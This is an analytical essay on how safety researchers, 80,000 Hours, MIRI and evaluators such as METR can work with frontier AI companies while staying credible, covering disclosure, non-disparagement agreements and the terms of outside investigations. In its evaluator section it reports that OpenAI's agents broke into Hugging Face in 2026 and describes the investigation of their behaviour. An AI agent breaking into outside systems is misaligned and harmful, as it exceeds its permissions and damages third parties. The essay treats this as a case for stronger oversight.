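Many worried researchers would like to help without giving public support. They could keep their help secret, but secrecy can hide a conflict of interest. Suppose a researcher advises a company in private and also writes newspaper articles about a bill that would regulate it. Her readers take her for an independent expert. Even if she isn't paid, she may want to keep her access to unreleased models or hope for a job later. If she argues against the bill, her readers can't take these interests into account. If a journalist discovers the arrangement, readers may stop believing even the parts she would have written anyway.

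Secrecy also lets the company decide who learns about her help. Its lobbyists could mention her name to a few legislators in a private meeting, and nobody who disagrees with the company would be there to ask what she actually thinks.

She can avoid most of this by disclosing that she advises the company while keeping the advice confidential. METR, the non-profit evaluator that Joe Benton joined, does something similar. According to METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026), only the researchers directly involved know which developer's unreleased model they are working on, and they refer to it by a codename. But METR publicly names OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon as companies it has worked with, so readers of its reports know about the relationships.

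### Carlsmith's published disagreements

Joe Carlsmith worried that his move to Anthropic would lead people to trust the company more than they should. He wrote publicly about the move partly to show anyone who cared how far his approval went. He admits the move does show some approval, since he would feel less comfortable at some of Anthropic's competitors. But he also says he is substantially more worried about misaligned AI than he thinks the typical Anthropic employee is. He might have pushed harder for regulation, and he would probably speak more openly about the danger of losing control of AI.

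He needs Anthropic's approval only for what he writes about his work there, though he also keeps its communications staff informally up to date on his other writing about AI. These are good terms for an employee, but they restrict him most on the subject where his inside knowledge would be most useful to the public. An outsider could say nearly as much about the other subjects.

Carlsmith says he won't feel obliged to defend Anthropic, or to speak up every time he disagrees with it. That is realistic, since few people could do their jobs while commenting on everything their employer did. But if he says nothing about a later decision, readers can't tell what he thinks of it. Three months after he started, for example, Anthropic dropped its pledge to halt development, which his November 2025 list of disagreements can't cover. He could solve this by updating the list every year.

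He also disclosed his financial interests. He already held shares in other companies that profit from AI, but he points out that Anthropic shares create a more direct conflict for someone who can influence the company's safety decisions. He plans to arrange his finances so that he can comfortably leave or see the shares lose value.

A legislator who hears that a prominent researcher worried about AI risk has joined Anthropic will probably never read Carlsmith's disclosure. Other safety researchers are more likely to read it, and they are also the people most likely to follow his example, so it may still prevent much of the harm he was worried about.

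### MIRI's qualified praise

When OpenAI published its plan for aligning AI in 2022, MIRI tried to support the publication without supporting the company. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares thought OpenAI's work was doing great harm, but they were glad the plan was public and wanted DeepMind and Anthropic to publish theirs. Yudkowsky wanted MIRI to say so.

In a colleague's write-up of his opinions, Soares credited OpenAI with talking to its critics and with making a much clearer effort at alignment than the AI laboratories of Google and Facebook. But he added that nobody should take this as encouragement for such companies to continue, or for anyone else to join them. He thought that doing better than a rival in one or two ways was only a weakly good sign and came nowhere near making up for the harm of having another company in the race.

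Praising a particular action gives a company a reason to repeat it, and may make the critic's other complaints more believable. But people who pass on the praise can easily leave out the warning. One reader posted a short summary that made it sound as if Soares thought Google's and Facebook's laboratories were also doing well by the standards of AI companies, which he didn't. A colleague asked for a correction and the reader made it. A company's recruiter would have much less reason to be so careful.

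Soares's colleague hoped that publishing plans would let researchers choose companies with better ones, so that companies would compete to have the most sensible plan. That would give companies a good reason to publish, but only if a good plan attracts staff, and MIRI had just said that it didn't want its praise to attract anyone.

### Listing a job while warning about the employer

80,000 Hours warns in its career review that some jobs at frontier companies might be extremely harmful, but the review also links to a list of openings at those companies. The list became controversial a few weeks after the outcry over OpenAI's severance terms. Raemon (2024) argued in *80,000 hours should remove OpenAI from the Job Board* that OpenAI had been too manipulative and reckless to deserve free help with recruitment.

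Raemon thought some people might still do good at OpenAI if they understood its culture and had a clear plan for dealing with it. But a job board also sends people who have neither. Raemon also disagreed with the charity's career review but didn't object to its publication, because it set out the arguments and left readers to decide.

Conor Barnes, who manages the board, replied that listing a job didn't mean endorsing the employer. The board exists to show people jobs where they can work on important problems or gain useful skills, and some are at organisations whose missions he disagrees with. He too had lost confidence that OpenAI would prioritise preventing a catastrophe. The charity had therefore cut its OpenAI listings to information security and direct safety work, and each carried a link to the career review.

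Critics made two further objections. The first was that OpenAI could call almost anything alignment. Raemon guessed there was a 60% chance that one listed job in "Alignment Science" was really capabilities work labelled as safety. Barnes relied on OpenAI's description of the team. He didn't expect it to be a straightforward lie, and said he would change his mind if the team's published research didn't match it.

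The second objection was that the listing couldn't do much good without acting as an endorsement. OpenAI was the best-known AI company, so anyone likely to do important safety work there would hear about its jobs anyway. The listing would mostly affect people who were hesitating, because they trusted 80,000 Hours. A warning might even make the job look better, since readers could assume that a cautious charity wouldn't list a dangerous job unless it was very valuable.

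This second objection is good, though it overlooks people who learn something from a listing, such as a security engineer who had never thought of working on AI. For everyone else, 80,000 Hours can't easily take credit for the applications while denying the endorsement that led to them. It would do better to say openly that it endorses the listed jobs and not the rest of the company, as Barnes nearly did. The charity later reworded the notices on the board to imply less approval, which one critic called an improvement but insufficient.

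### Should safety staff call for a ban?

Most safety staff at frontier companies have never published anything like Carlsmith's explanation. Buteau and Bagiński argued in *Safety researchers should take a public stance* (2025) that many of these staff would prefer a ban on dangerously capable AI to the present race, and should say so publicly. They also wanted influential staff to press their companies to let everyone speak without retaliation, and to tell the public if a company refused. They asked the wider AI safety community to praise people who join a company and speak out, but be deeply sceptical about the motives of those who join and keep quiet. In their view, silent employees with good intentions provide an alibi for people who join for worse reasons.

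In a comment on *Safety researchers should take a public stance*, Neel Nanda, who leads a safety team at Google DeepMind, declined to do so. He wrote that a ban might be nice in theory but had little political chance, and that governments would probably implement it badly. He also didn't think alignment was so hard that every current approach was doomed. Even if he had agreed, he wrote, a public statement would probably either go unnoticed or annoy people at the company and reduce his influence there. He asked readers to remember that a researcher who says nothing may simply disagree.

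Other employees' answers suggest he was right about that. Someone who worked on capabilities at OpenAI thought AI was very unlikely to kill or disempower humanity in the next few decades, and opposed a general ban. Someone who did similar work at Anthropic thought that stopping all capabilities progress worldwide for decades would be much better than the present course. This person stayed because they wanted Anthropic in particular to have more influence, and said they regularly told colleagues what they thought, with few social consequences. An outsider who knew only where these two people worked couldn't have guessed how much they disagreed.

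Soares sided with Buteau and Bagiński. He thought policymakers were confused about whether the danger was real, partly because so few people at the companies said that the world would be better off without the race. Many insiders say that AI is risky. Soares wanted them to add, if they believed it, that governments should stop every company, including their own, and that they themselves were doing the work only because others were. He said several elected officials had noticed that insiders weren't saying this. He thought such statements could help even if a ban wasn't achievable, because officials who understood the danger would probably make better decisions on other matters.

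Nanda doubted that a few more voices would matter when scientists as eminent as Geoffrey Hinton were already giving the warning. He would have been shocked if more than 50 of the thousands of employees had joined in. Soares accepted that even 50 might be hard to reach, but thought a dozen respected people at one company could make the opinion easier to express there. The two mostly agreed about researchers with no public profile. Nanda suggested that these researchers write and circulate an internal memo, and Soares thought an honest, brave attempt at this was probably even better than a public statement.

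The events of 2026 don't settle the argument. "Pacing the Frontier" attracted far more than 50 employees, but it asked for the means to slow down, not a ban, and two of the companies endorsed it. Evan Hubinger publicly agreed with Jacob Coxon about the danger and kept his job, which suggests that candour is less risky at Anthropic than Nanda expected it to be at Google DeepMind.

People also stay silent for reasons other than their employers. *Reasons to sign a statement to ban superintelligence* describes a later statement for people who had done alignment research, most of them outside the frontier companies. Some declined to sign even though they agreed with it.

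### What limits an insider's speech

Soares and Nanda disagreed most about interviews. Nanda explained that a large company usually lets staff talk to journalists only if it trusts them not to cause embarrassing headlines. It often insists on a right to edit podcasts, and podcast makers have reason to accept the edits because they want to interview other employees later. Nanda tries to say only true things and avoids topics where he can't say anything worthwhile. He admits that listeners may draw wrong conclusions from what he leaves out, but thinks they should assume that anyone who represents a large company isn't fully speaking their mind.

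Soares found this much more troubling. If a researcher may talk about alignment in public only by leaving out her view that the whole race is insane, he thinks she is helping to mislead people. He would rather she quit and gave that as her reason. But he advised first challenging any warning, because a press officer might have issued it out of habit. Nanda replied that the people who manage publicity are mostly not the people who decide how to train models, so a strict media policy is weak evidence of how much influence a safety researcher has.

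Nanda's reply is a fair defence of keeping the job, but it doesn't justify giving the interviews. A researcher could stay at the company and turn down any interview in which she couldn't mention her main worry. If many did this, though, the public would hear mostly from employees who had no such worry.

Confidentiality is another limit, and often a legitimate one. An employee shouldn't publish a security flaw or the design of an unreleased model. If her evidence is confidential, though, she can state her opinion but can't show why she holds it.

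Non-disparagement agreements go further, because they also forbid expressing the opinion. OpenAI used them, and Anthropic also had secret ones, which Carlsmith says was bad. He says Sam McCandlish gave a misleading impression of them when he first commented on Anthropic's behalf, though McCandlish later clarified. Anthropic has stopped using the agreements and no longer enforces the old ones.

The agreements harmed even people who never signed one, because they made it hard to learn anything from a former employee's silence. Suppose half the people who leave a badly run company criticise it, and a tenth of those who leave a well-run company do. If five people leave and none of them criticises the company, an outsider should multiply the odds that it is well run by about 19, assuming the five decide independently. If agreements silence nine in ten would-be critics, the outsider should multiply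 the odds by only 1.2. An outsider who doesn't know about the agreements will be far too confident that the company is well run.

Former employees may still have reasons to hold back. 80,000 Hours thinks a company could find other ways to pressure them not to act against its interests, and many of them still own shares. Fear can also keep people quiet when no rule forbids them to speak. A former OpenAI researcher who joined the discussion with Nanda remembered feeling vaguely afraid to speak in public, even when he hardly cared whether he stayed at the company. He suggested thinking of statements that it would be clearly unjust to fire someone for. If the company fired someone for making one, the public would learn something important about it.

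### Outside evaluators

An evaluator can't test an unreleased model unless the company gives her access, but her results are of little use unless people believe that she would have reported bad news. METR had this problem early on. It worked with OpenAI on GPT-4 and with Anthropic on Claude, and some people concluded that it had audited the models. *Clarifying METR's auditing role* corrected this impression, explaining that METR had worked under non-disclosure agreements that gave it no right to reveal what it found, and that it didn't claim to provide meaningful oversight.

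It got better terms in the summer of 2026, after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI invited two METR employees and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research to study what the agents had done. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, set out the terms in unusual detail:

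| Term | What OpenAI and the investigators agreed or did |
|---|---|
| Money | METR took no payment but used about $400,000 of free credits for OpenAI's models |
| Time | Two days on site at first, then two more visits, six days in total |
| Scope | Seven questions about 18 days of activity, which excluded how the behaviour arose in training and whether OpenAI's own investigation and remedies were adequate |
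| Access | More than a thousand unredacted transcripts and conversations with nine researchers, but no use of the main model involved |
| Publication | OpenAI could remove any non-public information apart from the general scope and terms of the work |

OpenAI also commented on the draft's emphasis and tone, and the investigators made some changes in response. They depend on good relations with companies, and they worried that a company that regretted inviting them might discourage others from doing the same. They say these concerns affected some drafting and redaction decisions, but that they stand by their conclusions.

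The most useful term was a statement on the first page that, except where the report notes otherwise, OpenAI removed nothing important to the investigators' conclusions. Readers can't check this, but they don't have to guess whether the investigators thought a deletion mattered. If OpenAI had insisted on hiding something important, the investigators could have said so without revealing what it was.

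OpenAI published its own account on the same day. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, covered the reports together and pointed to what OpenAI still hadn't disclosed. Some commenters on *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior* were much harsher. One complained that three people with seven permitted questions couldn't find out whether the break-in was part of a wider pattern. Another said nobody should call the report independent, because OpenAI could delete material and refuse access next time. He praised the investigators but blamed OpenAI, which he thought had gained the good publicity of an independent investigation without the scrutiny.

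"Nobody should call it independent" goes a little too far. OpenAI didn't choose the conclusions, and the investigators published several facts that embarrassed the company. As another reader pointed out, having their report is also much better than having only OpenAI's version. But a right to remove non-public information is very broad when nearly all the evidence is non-public, and the worry about future access is justified.

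Suppose a blunt report would do 2 units more good than a tactful one, but would also add a 50% chance that the company refuses the evaluator's next five investigations, each worth 1 unit. The expected loss of future work is 2.5 units, which is more than the 2 units gained, so even an honest evaluator has a reason to be tactful. Readers who understand this will give less weight to anything favourable she writes.

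In September 2026 Dario Amodei's essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* proposed that outside evaluators work inside the companies. Anthropic committed to this, and Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would match it, the news agency ANI reported. A permanent evaluator could notice trouble before it became an incident, and wouldn't have to learn how the company works during a two-day visit. METR's staff had said some years earlier that evaluators were limited less by their own capacity than by the companies' willingness to give access, especially for lighter work such as having someone on site to observe.

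But an embedded evaluator would also eat lunch with the people she assesses, and her presence would keep reassuring the public whatever she found. If she could publish only what the company allowed, she might be in much the same position as a safety employee, except that outsiders would trust her more.

### Terms that make help believable

Outsiders first need to know who pays. Disclosure should also cover free computing credits, shares, family ties and hopes of future work, since any of these can influence a person as much as a fee. Without disclosure, people can contribute to a project without knowing who funds it, as happened to the mathematicians who wrote problems for FrontierMath, which OpenAI had funded. METR runs on donations and promises to disclose in its assessments any conflict of interest that it can't remove. It should also ask people it hires from AI companies whether they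 still hold shares, because 80,000 Hours warns that a remaining stake may worry employers who value independence.

An evaluator also needs a right to publish. The company can reasonably ask her to leave out details of security flaws and trade secrets, but the agreement should list these categories and set a deadline, perhaps 30 days, after which she may publish even if the company hasn't replied. She should be free to say what kind of material the company removed and whether it affected her conclusions, as Wijk and colleagues did.

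She must also be free to criticise the company, including on subjects outside her assignment and after it ends. This is the hardest term to secure, because a company that dislikes a report can always give another reason for not inviting her back. A contract guaranteeing access for three years would remove most of the danger in the example above. Legislators could go further and require an outside investigation after any serious incident, as one critic of the OpenAI arrangement suggested.

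None of these terms helps much if the evaluator can't see enough to judge. After the break-in at Hugging Face, METR said a thorough investigation would require running every model involved, reading complete transcripts, interviewing staff and searching the training data for similar behaviour, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. OpenAI allowed only part of this for the August report.

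A single adviser has much less bargaining power than METR, but she can ask for the same things on a smaller scale. Before she starts, she could ask the company to agree in writing that she may disclose the relationship and her pay, and criticise the company in public on anything that doesn't involve its secrets. If it refuses, she might still decide that the work is important enough to do. She should then stop commenting in public on that company, or on laws that would affect it, because her readers couldn't know what she had agreed to leave out.
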